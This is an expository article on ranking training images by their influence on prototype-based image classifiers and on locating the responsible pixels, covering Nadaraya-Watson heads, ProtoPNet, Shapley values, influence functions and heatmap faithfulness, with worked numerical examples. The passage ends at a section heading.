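# Ranking Training Images by Their Influence on a Prototype Classifier and Locating the Pixels Responsible

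## Prototype classifiers, influence and heatmaps

A prototype classifier labels an image by comparing it with reference examples of each class and picking the class whose examples lie closest. Most image-recognition networks instead turn the image into numbers and multiply them by fixed weights to compute a score for each class, so a person who asks why a photograph was labelled "zebra" can only be shown the weights. With a prototype classifier, that person can often be shown training images to compare with the photograph, which are easier to inspect. The design has become popular where people have to justify decisions. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, counted 486 studies of prototypes in medical imaging alone, 401 of them published from 2024 onward.

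Checking a classifier's prediction requires knowing which training images influenced it and which pixels in those images mattered. Suppose a classifier labels a new photograph (the test image) "zebra", and a heatmap over that photograph highlights the stripes. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, use this case to show that the heatmap doesn't reveal whether the network learned stripes from photographs of zebras or from some unrelated pattern in the training data. A list of influential training images can rank one photograph first without showing whether the stripes, the grass or a watermark in the corner made it influential. Methods that score training examples by their effect on a prediction are called training data attribution, and methods that score parts of an input, such as pixels, are called feature attribution. Finding both the influential training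 images and the pixels responsible requires elements of each.

### Encoders, embeddings and distances

A prototype classifier compares images by their embeddings rather than their pixels. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network, the encoder, computes from an image. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, reduced colour photographs of 84 by 84 pixels to 1,600 numbers each. Two images count as similar when their embeddings are close together, usually measured by Euclidean distance, which is straight-line distance extended to many dimensions.

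Training adjusts the encoder's weights, the numerical settings inside the network, until images of the same class tend to have neighbouring embeddings and images of different classes do not. Two images therefore count as similar if they share the features that helped to separate the classes in the training set. These may be features a person would pick out, but they may also include shortcuts, which predict the label in the training data without being part of the object, such as the text markers that hospitals print on X-rays.

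### Three kinds of prototype

The simplest prototype is the class mean. Snell and colleagues take all the embedded examples of a class and average them:

cₖ = (1/Nₖ) Σ f(xᵢ)

Here f is the encoder, and the sum runs over the Nₖ examples xᵢ of class k. A test image x then gets a probability for each class that falls off exponentially with its distance d from the class mean:

p(k | x) = exp(−d(f(x), cₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(f(x), cⱼ))

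If a test image lies at distance 1 from the zebra mean and 3 from the horse mean, and there are no other classes, the zebra probability is about 88 per cent. Snell and colleagues found that classification was much more accurate with squared Euclidean distance than with cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two embeddings. Averaging suits squared Euclidean distance because the mean of a set of points is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them.

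They also showed that with this distance the classifier is equivalent to a linear one, the ordinary last layer of a neural network, with weights 2cₖ for class k. Calling a vector a prototype does not change the calculation, and Le and colleagues likewise write that comparison with prototypes does not by itself make a model more interpretable than a linear classifier. A class mean is an average of embeddings, and there may be no photograph with that embedding.

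Stored training images avoid this difficulty. *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification* (Wang and Sabuncu, 2022) describes a classifier that compares the test image with every image in a set of training images, called the support images. Each support image gets a weight that decreases with its distance from the test image. The weights add up to one, and the probability of "zebra" is the total weight of the support images with that label, so each image's weight is its contribution to the score of its class. When the whole training set was used as support images, prediction on a dataset of 200 bird species took about twice as long as with an ordinary last layer. Error rates were close to the ordinary layer's, lower on some datasets and higher on others.

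Wang and Sabuncu also tried one reference per class, either the class mean or the real training image nearest to it. On the bird dataset, with one of their two encoders, the error rate was 46.6 per cent with the means and 47.8 per cent with the images, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. Using a real image that can be shown for each class therefore reduced accuracy only slightly here. But if the classifier in use still compares inputs with the mean, that image is not the reason for the class score.

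The third kind is the part prototype, a learned embedding that stands for a small region such as a bird's head. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li et al., 2018) introduced it with a network named ProtoPNet. The network's encoder keeps the layout of the image, turning a bird photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid with a separate embedding for each cell. ProtoPNet has 10 prototypes for each of 200 bird species, 2,000 in total, and training adjusts them together with the encoder. One term in the training objective pulls the embedding of at least one cell in every training image towards a prototype of that image's class, and another pushes the image's cell embeddings away from the prototypes of other classes.

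At this stage the prototypes are lists of numbers not yet tied to actual image patches. A projection step then replaces each one with the embedding of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class. To classify a test image, ProtoPNet finds the patch in it closest to each prototype, converts the distance into a similarity score, and computes a weighted sum of the scores for each class. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 for similarity to a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for similarity to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

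### Two routes from a training image to a prediction

A training image can affect a prototype classifier's prediction in two ways. It can contribute to what the classifier compares the input with, as a stored support image, one of the images averaged into a class mean, or the source of the patch for a part prototype. The distance from the input to that support image, mean or prototype then enters the score. The image can also have shaped the encoder's weights during training, and deleting it from the store does not remove this effect.

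Removing a training photograph can mean two things. If we remove a zebra photograph from the store and leave the encoder alone, the comparison loses one entry and every other distance stays the same. If we remove it before training and train the network again, the encoder may change, which would shift the embedding of every image, including the test image. These two removals can affect the classification differently. A zebra photograph far from the test image has almost no weight in the comparison, but it could have been one of the few from which the encoder learned to detect stripes.

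Influence is the change in a prediction, or in its loss (a number that measures how wrong the prediction is), when a training image is removed or given more weight. A training image can affect a prediction directly or through the model parameters, so a measure of influence needs to specify which effect it covers. Wang and Sabuncu measure how support images affect the prediction directly, "and not indirectly through the model parameters". They contrast their measure with the influence functions that Koh and Liang brought to neural networks in 2017, which estimate the effect through training.

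A displayed prototype shows what ProtoPNet compares an image with when classifying it, but not all the training images that influenced the comparison. Chen and colleagues argue that ProtoPNet's explanations differ from post-hoc ones because the network actually uses them in classification. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, likewise distinguish models that are explainable by design from explanations fitted to a finished model. The argument holds for the direct route, since the distance to the displayed patch goes into the score. But every bird photograph in the training set helped to train ProtoPNet's encoder, and at most 2,000 patches represent them. The encoder also started from weights that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs. The projection step never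 searches ImageNet, so a photograph there may have influenced what the encoder treats as similar even though it cannot appear as a prototype.

Bacha and George built an example in which only the training data could explain a classifier's errors. They put a red square in the corner of the sheep photographs in a training set of sheep and cows, then trained an ordinary classifier on it. The network came to rely on the square and often labelled sheep without one as cows. A standard heatmap over one of these misclassified photographs highlighted mostly the sheep. It could not highlight the square, which was missing from the test image.

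### How the main heatmaps work

A heatmap method scores each pixel or region of an image by its effect on a number that the network computes from that image. Most methods were first developed for class scores. A similarity heatmap instead uses the image's similarity to a prototype. An influence heatmap uses the influence of a training image on one test prediction and is drawn over the training image. The four families below provide the methods for computing both.

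Input gradients are the most direct way to make a heatmap. A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the class score changes when that pixel changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. The maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found one likely reason in *SmoothGrad*. When they altered an image too slightly for a person to notice, the gradient at one pixel changed sharply while the predicted class stayed the same. SmoothGrad reduces this jitter by adding fresh random noise to each of many copies of the image, computing a map for each copy and averaging the maps. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well in their examples, and using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. Gradients have another weakness, which is that a feature can matter so much that the score has levelled off, leaving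 the gradient close to zero.

Grad-CAM works further inside the network, usually at the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of coarse grids (feature maps) that each respond to some pattern. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each cell of a feature map, then average these gradients to get one weight for the map. They sum the weighted maps and set negative values to zero, leaving only evidence for the class. The result is a small grid, 14 by 14 in the networks they used, which they enlarge to the size of the image. This heatmap is good at separating a cat from a dog in the same picture but poor at showing fine detail. Enlarging the grid also makes it look more precise than it is. As Le and colleagues point out for prototype patches, one cell in a deep network can depend on pixels well outside the area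 it appears to cover.

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the score itself among the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, pass the score back one layer at a time under a conservation rule, which keeps the total the same at every layer. Their basic scheme divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed +3 and −1, they receive 9 and −3, which again add up to 6. Pixels with positive relevance are evidence for the class, and pixels with negative relevance are evidence against it. Bach and colleagues warn that the decomposition is not unique and that conservation does not ensure it is meaningful. They give a rule that satisfies conservation but assigns every pixel the same sign as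 the prediction, which would mean that no image ever contains evidence both for and against a class.

Masking does not use gradients or internal layers. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered part of the image with a grey square and observed the classifier's output. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (a 2016 overview of such methods) describes how to make a heatmap this way. The square moves across the image in fixed steps, left to right and top to bottom, and the change in output at each position gives the value for that area. The method is appealing because it directly measures how the output changes when part of the image is covered. However, the network must run again for every position, and the choice of fill is somewhat arbitrary, since a grey square is itself unusual in a photograph.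 Some researchers use random pixels instead.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

All of these methods produce pictures that can look right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. One of their examples, from language systems, is a component that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones, so its text will sound sensible whatever the classifier beside it computes. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people will act on it.

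A heatmap that highlights the object in an image looks plausible, but it may not show what the classifier relied on. Smilkov and colleagues, who had no correct maps to compare with, judged theirs partly by whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background, which is a test of plausibility. They added that the speckle in a raw gradient map might accurately describe what the network does. If a classifier has learned a shortcut, such as relying on the text marker in an X-ray, a faithful map should highlight the marker and not the lung, even though that map would look wrong.

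Plausibility is also much easier to measure than faithfulness. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) notes that user studies can assess plausibility. Faithfulness concerns the model rather than the viewer, and no one can observe a network's reasons directly, so researchers rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because these proxies make different assumptions and their results can change with the task and the model.

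Selvaraju and colleagues used masking as their proxy for faithfulness. Over 2,510 images, they compared Grad-CAM's ranking of regions with the ranking from masked patches and found a correlation of 0.254, where 1 would be the same order and 0 no relation. By this measure, Grad-CAM was more faithful than the older methods they tested, which scored between 0.168 and 0.220. The agreement was still weak, with most of the ordering in one map missing from the other.

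Prototypes need the same scrutiny as heatmaps but have rarely received it. Le and colleagues examined 101 medical imaging papers in detail. Of these, 26 explain predictions by showing image parts or whole cases, and four of those 26 test whether the explanations are faithful.

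## Exact contributions of stored images

With the encoder held fixed, algebra gives the exact effect of removing a stored image from a prototype classifier. This requires one trained model and a short calculation per image, but it leaves out any effect the image had on the encoder during training. The usual measure, leave-one-out influence, requires many more models. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) defines it as the change in test loss after retraining without one example, so scoring n examples takes n + 1 trained models, or 5,795 for the 5,794 training photographs in Wang and Sabuncu's bird dataset.

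### Weights and support influence

Wang and Sabuncu call their classifier a Nadaraya-Watson head, after two statisticians who proposed this kind of weighted average in 1964. A support image at distance dᵢ from the test image gets the weight

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/τ)

where distance is Euclidean and τ, the temperature, sets how quickly the weights fall off. Wang and Sabuncu normally use τ = 1. The probability of a class is the total weight of its support images.

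Removing an image deletes its weight w, and dividing the remaining weights by 1 − w makes them add up to one again. If the true class had probability p, its new probability is (p − w)/(1 − w) when the removed image belonged to that class, and p/(1 − w) when it did not. The loss is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. Wang and Sabuncu define support influence as the rise in this loss after the removal:

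- for an image of the true class, log[(1 − w)/(1 − w/p)]
- for an image of any other class, log(1 − w)

A positive value means the image helped the classifier reach the right answer, and a negative value means it hurt. Suppose the store holds two images of the true class, A and B, and one image of another class, C. The true class starts with a probability of 0.8.

| Image | Class | Weight | True-class probability after removal | Support influence |
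|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.288 |
| B | true | 0.3 | 0.714 | 0.113 |
| C | other | 0.2 | 1.000 | −0.223 |

Sorting by weight gives A, B, C. Sorting by the size of the influence gives A, C, B, even though C has the smallest weight. For small weights, the influence of a true-class image is roughly w(1 − p)/p, while that of any other image is roughly −w. At p = 0.8, a true-class image has about a quarter as much influence per unit of weight as a wrong-class image. Below p = 0.5, the few true-class images in the store have more influence per unit of weight than the others.

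Wang and Sabuncu prove that influence rises with weight among true-class images and falls with weight among the others. A list of the most helpful images therefore consists of the true-class images in descending order of weight. The influence formula adds a sign and a common scale for comparing the two groups.

The formula requires the true label, so it cannot explain a prediction on a new, unlabelled photograph. Wang and Sabuncu use it to diagnose errors on labelled photographs, including a bird and a flower. The predicted class can replace the true one, but a positive influence then means only that the stored image supported the prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct.

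### Duplicates and averages over many removals

Removing images one at a time can miss shared effects. If ten near-identical zebra photographs each have a weight of 0.1 and no other image has any weight, removing one leaves the zebra probability at 1. Each photograph therefore has an influence of zero, although together they account for the whole prediction. If an image is the only one of its class in the store, however, removing it cuts the class's probability to zero, which makes its influence infinite.

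The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, handles both cases. It averages the change in a score when an image joins a subset of the other images, over all such subsets, with a weight that depends only on the subset's size. If the score is the true class's share of the total weight, and an empty store scores zero, the Shapley values of A, B and C are 0.519, 0.462 and −0.181. They add up to 0.8, the true class's probability with all three images. B now counts for much more than C because most of its value comes from subsets without A, where B supplies all of the true-class weight. The ten zebra photographs get 0.1 each.

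The number of subsets doubles with every added image, so direct calculation soon becomes impossible. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) gives a shortcut for classifiers that weight the K nearest training examples equally. Unequal weights are harder because the divisor changes with each subset. Lyu and Peng (2026), in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression*, solved this by rounding the weights to a fixed number of levels and grouping subsets whose nearest neighbours have the same total weight. All subsets in a group share one divisor, so their scores can be summed together. With K = 5 and 100,000 synthetic training points, the algorithm took 8.5 seconds per test point. The method also works for classifiers that score the correct class by its share of the weight, as in the example above.

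Lyu and Peng's experiments used regression datasets rather than images, but they show that an approximate ranking can differ greatly from the exact one. They compared rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders. Rounding the weights to eight levels produced rankings whose correlation with those from unrounded weights averaged 0.962 and was 0.890 in the worst case. The usual alternative is to sample random orderings of the data. With 10 test points and the same computing time as the exact method, the sampled ranking's correlation with the exact one fell from 0.93 at 150 training points to 0.34 at 100,000. However, when Lyu and Peng removed the most or least valuable points and refitted the model, the exact and sampled values did about equally well. Exactness matters more to someone who reads the ranking as an explanation than to someone who uses it to clean a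 dataset.

### Class-mean prototypes

A class mean has no separate weight for each image, but the effect of a removal still follows from the definition that Snell and colleagues use. Let q be the embedding of the test image, c the mean of a class's n embeddings, and eᵢ the embedding to remove. The mean moves away from the removed image, to c − (eᵢ − c)/(n − 1). If the class score is the negative squared distance −‖q − c‖², expanding the square gives

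fall in score = 2(q − c)·(eᵢ − c)/(n − 1) + ‖eᵢ − c‖²/(n − 1)²

The first term is positive when the image and the test embedding lie in broadly the same direction from the mean, because the image was then pulling the mean towards the test embedding. The second term is never negative and is largest for outliers. It shrinks faster than the first as the class grows, so in a large class the ranking depends almost entirely on the first term. A class with one image has no leave-one-out value, because removing that image leaves nothing to average.

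A one-dimensional example shows how this differs from finding the nearest image. If a class has embeddings 1, 4 and 10 and the test embedding is 6, the class mean is 5 and the class score is −1.

| Embedding | Distance to test image | Contribution to class score | Mean after removal | Change in score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 5.5 | +0.75 |
| 10 | 4 | +3 | 2.5 | −11.25 |

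Each stored image contributes (2(q − c)·(eᵢ − c) − ‖q − c‖²)/n to the score, and these contributions add up to −‖q − c‖². Other splits are possible because the squared mean contains products of embeddings from different images.

The table ranks the images as 4, 10, 1 by similarity, 10, 4, 1 by contribution, and 10, 1, 4 by influence, from most supportive to least. The nearest image, 4, ranks last by influence because removing it moves the mean up, closer to the test embedding. Removing 1 moves the mean past the test embedding to a point equally far away on the other side, so the score stays the same.

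These differences can decide the label. If a rival class has its mean at 8, its score is −4, and the first class wins with a probability of about 95 per cent. Without the image at 10, the first class's score drops to −12.25 and its probability to less than 0.1 per cent. Someone who looked only at the nearest photograph would miss the effect of the image at 10.

Cluster centres raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Wang and Sabuncu can save time by replacing a class's support images with a few centres, each the average of a group of similar embeddings. A centre is not a real image, but the formula for a class mean applies to it as long as the groups do not change. Wang and Sabuncu suggest using centres for routine predictions and returning to the full support set to examine doubtful cases. The two versions have similar error rates overall but can disagree on a particular photograph, and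 the full set would then explain a prediction that the faster version did not make.

### Scores that are sums

Ranking is simplest when a class score is a plain sum. SIC, for example, computes each class score by adding up an image's similarities to that class's support images. Removing one support image subtracts its term without changing the others, so its contribution to the score equals its influence on the score. Sorting the terms therefore ranks the support images by both measures, and near-duplicates each keep their full value.

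ProtoPNet's class score is a weighted sum of an image's similarities to part prototypes. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues report a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of the species' head and 4.392 to one of its wing. Training starts with weights of 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for those of other classes, and a final stage adjusts the weights, pushing the negative ones towards zero. If both woodpecker prototypes have a weight of 1, the head contributes about one and a half times as much to the score as the wing.

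Ranking prototypes by similarity alone can give the wrong order when their weights differ. In *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks*, Narayanan and Bergen (2026) multiply each similarity by the learned weight for the predicted class and sort the results. Their classifier is for images with several data channels, such as satellite bands, and has separate prototypes for each channel. They tested it on composites of handwritten digits in which the label depended on a single channel. For one image labeled 2, the three largest of 150 contributions came from prototypes of a 2 in the correct channel.

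A prototype that contributes a lot to one class's score can have little effect on the choice between classes. Suppose a prototype has a similarity of 5 to the test image, a weight of 1.0 for "zebra" and a weight of 0.9 for "horse". It contributes 5 to the zebra score but adds only 0.5 to zebra's lead over horse. Ranking prototypes by their effect on that choice requires multiplying each similarity by the difference between the prototype's two weights.

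*Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (Boneh Shitrit, Kedem and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that uses only positive evidence to tell male from female gazelles in camera-trap photographs. It has a fixed encoder and 96 prototypes, each a set of several patch embeddings. Since the weights cannot be negative and the classifier adds no constant, each class score is exactly the sum of its prototypes' contributions. The classifier's macro-F1, which averages performance over the two sexes, was 0.878, slightly below the 0.891 of an ordinary linear layer on the same embeddings.

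The sum is exact over prototypes, but a prototype need not match any training image. Boneh Shitrit and colleagues start each prototype from real patches, but training then changes it. The photographs they display are the training images that activate the finished prototype most strongly, so deleting one would not remove the prototype's term from the sum. ProtoPNet's prototypes do match training patches, but removing a source image and repeating the projection step would replace its patch with the next nearest one. The class score would then change by the difference between the two terms.

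*ProtoSolo* (2025) shortens the explanation by keeping only the most similar prototype of each class. The woodpecker's head prototype would then supply the whole similarity of 6.499. Removing it would lower the similarity by only 2.107, because the wing prototype would become the most similar one. Removing the wing prototype instead would change nothing. The head prototype's listed contribution would therefore be about three times the effect of removing it.

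### Ranking test images for one prototype

The same scores can also rank test images. In a table with a row for each test image and a column for each prototype, sorting a row ranks the prototypes behind one prediction, and sorting a column ranks the test images by one prototype's contribution. All the scores in a column share the same class weight, so if that weight is positive, sorting by similarity gives the same order as sorting by contribution. The two orders can differ for the Nadaraya-Watson head, because its divisor varies between test images. A support image equally far from two test images can have a large weight for one and a small weight for the other, depending on how close the other support images are.

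Sorting a column helps show what a prototype responds to. Chen and colleagues searched the training and test sets for the patches nearest to three ProtoPNet prototypes. The nearest patches showed the heads of black-footed albatrosses for one prototype, the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers for another, and the feet of a gull for the third. Prototypes whose nearest training patches came from a mixture of classes usually represented background, and they could remove these prototypes automatically.

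Boneh Shitrit and colleagues displayed the 20 test photographs that most strongly activated each of their main prototypes. Most of these prototypes responded to horns, necks or bodies, but three responded to habitat, which can correlate with sex because of camera placement and animal behavior. Removing these three and briefly retraining lowered macro-F1 from 0.878 to 0.874, so the classifier made little use of them. Background could still affect the other prototypes through their patch embeddings.

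A prototype that looks wrong may still be useful evidence. For each digit, Narayanan and Bergen identified the prototype that most often made the largest contribution across correctly classified images. For most digits it was a patch of the same digit, but for 8 it was a patch of a 2, and for 5 it was a blank patch. The blank patch made sense because images with odd labels had an empty right-hand side in the channels that mattered. Narayanan and Bergen attributed the patch of a 2 to a possible resemblance between 2 and 8. The classifier was 97.8 per cent accurate on this task.

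### Influence on the class rather than the prediction

Some methods use "influence" to mean an image's effect on its class. *Influential Prototypical Networks for Few Shot Learning* (Roy Chowdhury and Bathula, 2021) proposes IPNet, a classifier that replaces the plain class mean with a weighted one. IPNet measures how far the class mean moves when each support image is left out, normalises these shifts, and subtracts each from 1 to get the image's "influence weight". Typical images therefore get higher weights than images that move the mean a long way.

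For the class with embeddings 1, 4 and 10, the shifts are 2, 0.5 and 2.5. Dividing each shift by their total and subtracting the result from 1 gives weights of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. The image at 4 gets the most weight and the image at 10 the least, which reverses their order of influence on the test image at 6. The weighted mean is 4.6, further from that test image than the plain mean.

IPNet computes its weights without using a test image, so they are the same for every prediction. But an image's influence on a prediction can change sign from one test image to another. For a test embedding of 2, removing the image at 10 would raise the plain class score by 8.75, and the image at 1 would be the most supportive.

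IPNet's weights improved classification when Roy Chowdhury and Bathula tested it on skin diseases with only a few labelled images each. With two diseases and three images per disease from the ISIC-2018 collection, its accuracy was 79.0 per cent, compared with 65.5 per cent for plain class means and 76.3 per cent for an earlier weighting scheme. These results support giving outliers less weight when building a prototype, but they do not show whether the weights explain individual predictions.

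### Poor matches

The weights in a Nadaraya-Watson head add up to one, so some support image looks relevant even when none resembles the test image. With τ = 1, two support images at distances 1 and 2 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. At distances 101 and 102 they get the same weights, because only the difference between the distances matters. The weights also depend on the temperature τ, which Wang and Sabuncu vary between 0.5 and 3 to make the classifier's confidence match its accuracy. At τ = 3, the first weight drops from 0.73 to 0.58. Showing the raw distances beside the weights would reveal a poor match, if typical distances are available for comparison.

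The stored images may also include none of the test image's class, in which case all the weight goes to images of wrong classes. *Learning Invariant Representations with a Nonparametric Nadaraya-Watson Head* (2023) notes that this can happen when it limits the support set to images from one environment, meaning one source of data.

Boneh Shitrit and colleagues deal with a similar problem when they match the parts of a prototype to patches of a photograph. A gazelle in profile may show only one horn, and a forced match for the second would land on the background. Their classifier can leave a part largely unmatched if its best match falls below a learned threshold. At the starting threshold of 0.2, a part keeps 95 per cent of its matching weight if its best cosine similarity is 0.5, but only 12 per cent if it is 0. The classifier still includes unmatched parts when it averages over the prototype,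 so they lower the prototype's score. This shows which parts have weak evidence, although the probabilities of the two sexes must still add up to one.

### Dependence on the encoder

A ranking of training images is exact only for the embeddings used to compute it. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, trained an ordinary image classifier and took embeddings from each of its 20 convolutional layers in turn. For each test image, they retrieved the k nearest training images and predicted the most common label. Each retrieved image has weight 1/k, so the ten neighbours they display in order of similarity all contribute equally.

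For one photograph of a blue car, embeddings from the early layers retrieved images with similar colours and textures. Middle layers retrieved cars with similar bonnets and headlights, and the deepest layers retrieved some vehicles that looked quite different. The nearest-neighbour vote matched the original network's accuracy on that dataset at layers 16 and 19, but its accuracy fell sharply at layer 15, where the neighbours came from several classes. The neighbours retrieved at each layer correctly explain the vote at that layer, but they are not an exact account of the original network, which does not vote among neighbours. Even where the two have similar accuracy, their predictions for individual images can still differ.

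Wang and Sabuncu also ranked training images by distance in an ordinary classifier's embeddings. The ten nearest shared the test image's label less often than with the Nadaraya-Watson head, whose training explicitly brings images of the same class together.

The algebra also requires the embeddings to stay the same when the store changes. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes classifiers for tabular data that use the same weighted average of training labels, but their embeddings depend on the whole training set. Deleting one row can therefore change the embeddings of all the others, so the row's original weight no longer determines the effect of removing it. A fixed image encoder avoids this problem at prediction time, although its embeddings still depend on the images used to train it.

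## Estimating influence that passes through training

Leave-one-out influence, the change in test loss after retraining without an image, includes the image's effect on the encoder:

influence of image i = L(z, θ₋ᵢ) − L(z, θ)

Here z is the test image with its label, L is the loss, θ is the network's parameters after normal training, and θ₋ᵢ is the parameters after training without image i. A positive value means the image helped, as with support influence. The definition applies to any training image, whether or not the classifier also uses it as a support image.

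Scoring every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, by removing it and retraining would take 50,000 runs. The runs would also differ for reasons unrelated to the removed image, because networks usually start from random parameters and receive their training images in random order. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that earlier methods therefore estimate how newly trained networks would behave on average. Explaining why one particular network mislabelled a photograph instead requires estimating how removing an image would have changed that network, which is well defined only if the starting parameters and the order of the images stay fixed.

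### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoid retraining by starting with a much smaller change than removal. They give one training image slightly more weight and calculate how the parameters would respond. Training minimises the average loss R(θ) over n images, and g(zᵢ) is the gradient of image i's loss with respect to the parameters. The derivation has five steps:

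1. Give image i a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(zᵢ, θ). Call the new minimum θ_ε.
2. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇R(θ_ε) + ε∇L(zᵢ, θ_ε) = 0.
3. Approximate these gradients by straight lines around the old minimum θ, where ∇R(θ) = 0. Without the terms in ε², this leaves H(θ_ε − θ) + εg(zᵢ) = 0. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction.
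4. Solve for the shift in the parameters: θ_ε − θ = −εH⁻¹g(zᵢ).
5. Removing the image means setting ε to −1/n, which shifts the parameters by (1/n)H⁻¹g(zᵢ). Multiply this by the gradient of the test loss, g(z).

The result is the estimated change in test loss:

influence of image i ≈ (1/n) g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(zᵢ)

The training gradient g(zᵢ) gives the direction in which the image pulls the parameters. H⁻¹ accounts for how much the other training images limit that movement, which is less in directions where the loss curves little. Koh and Liang tested the effect of this term on a simple classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training image with the test image's label appeared to help the prediction, but many of them hurt it. By contrast, in a Nadaraya-Watson head with a fixed encoder, removing a support image of the true class never improves the prediction.

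The class-mean example with embeddings 1, 4 and 10 shows how large the error can be. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and its loss on a value x is ½(θ − x)². Training on the three values sets θ to their mean, 5, and H equals 1. For a test value of 6:

| Removed value | Estimated change in test loss | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.33 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| 10 | +1.67 | +5.63 |

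The estimate correctly ranks 10 as the most helpful value but puts the other two in the wrong order. Removing one of three values is a large change. With 1,000 copies of each value, the estimate for removing a single 10 would be within about 0.1 per cent of the true change.

For a network with ten million parameters, H has 100 trillion entries, too many to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoid forming H by computing H⁻¹g(z) once for each test image, using an iterative method that needs only products of H with a vector. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient. They then multiply the result by the gradient of every training image. This is still slow. When Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) applied the method to only the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network in *DualView*, it took about 13 minutes per test image.

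### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the training loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Strict convexity also allows H to be inverted. Neural networks usually meet neither assumption, because their training loss has many low points and long flat stretches, and people often stop training early. Some curvatures in H can then be zero or negative.

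Koh and Liang's remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + λI to add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. If the curvature in some direction is 0.001, inverting H multiplies that part of the gradient by 1,000. With λ = 0.01, the factor is 91. Damping keeps the estimates stable, but it can change the ranking because it reduces the estimated influence most for images that mainly affect the flat directions. With this value of λ, the estimates for a small network that had not converged had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of actual retraining.

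A fixed λ doesn't help if any curvature is below −λ. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes a common alternative, the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters. This matrix has no negative curvatures, so adding any positive λ makes it invertible.

Mitsuka, Golestan and colleagues (2025) show in *TLXML* how much the treatment of H can matter. They study networks that learn from many small classification tasks, and they score whole tasks rather than single images. In one experiment, they reused each of 128 training tasks as a test task and checked where it ranked among the training tasks. The network had 1,285 parameters, and 92 of the curvatures in H were negative. With the ordinary inverse, the identical task ranked 12.6 places below the top on average. When they ignored the directions of negative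 curvature, it always ranked first, even when they kept only the 64 largest curvatures. With only the eight largest, it fell to 8.6 places below the top. The gradients were the same throughout, so these differences came entirely from how they inverted H.

### Two classifiers of fish and dogs

Koh and Liang used influence functions to show that two classifiers can label the same photograph correctly for different reasons. They trained both classifiers on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish from ImageNet. One was Inception v3, an image-recognition network, with every layer but the last frozen. The other was a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to separate classes by the widest gap. Its radial basis function (RBF) kernel measured similarity by the distance between the images' raw pixels.

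The SVM's loss has a corner where the second derivative doesn't exist, and influence functions greatly overestimated the effect of removing images. Koh and Liang solved this by using a slightly rounded version of the loss to calculate influence.

For a photograph of a fish that both classifiers labelled correctly, a training image's influence on the SVM depended largely on its pixel distance from the photograph. Nearby fish mostly helped, nearby dogs mostly hurt, and distant images had almost no effect, so the SVM behaved much like a nearest-neighbour classifier. Influence on Inception was much less related to pixel distance, and some of the most helpful training images were photographs of dogs. Inception's two most helpful images suggested that it had learned the distinctive features of clownfish, while the SVM's two were only superficially similar to the test image.

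A list of nearest neighbours would probably have left out those dogs, which the network represented very differently from the fish. They could help the network classify the fish because they shaped the boundary between the two classes. The comparison covers only one test image. Because Inception's encoder was frozen, the 1,800 photographs could affect only the network's last layer, and the ranking leaves out the ImageNet photographs that had trained the encoder.

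### Adding up gradients during training

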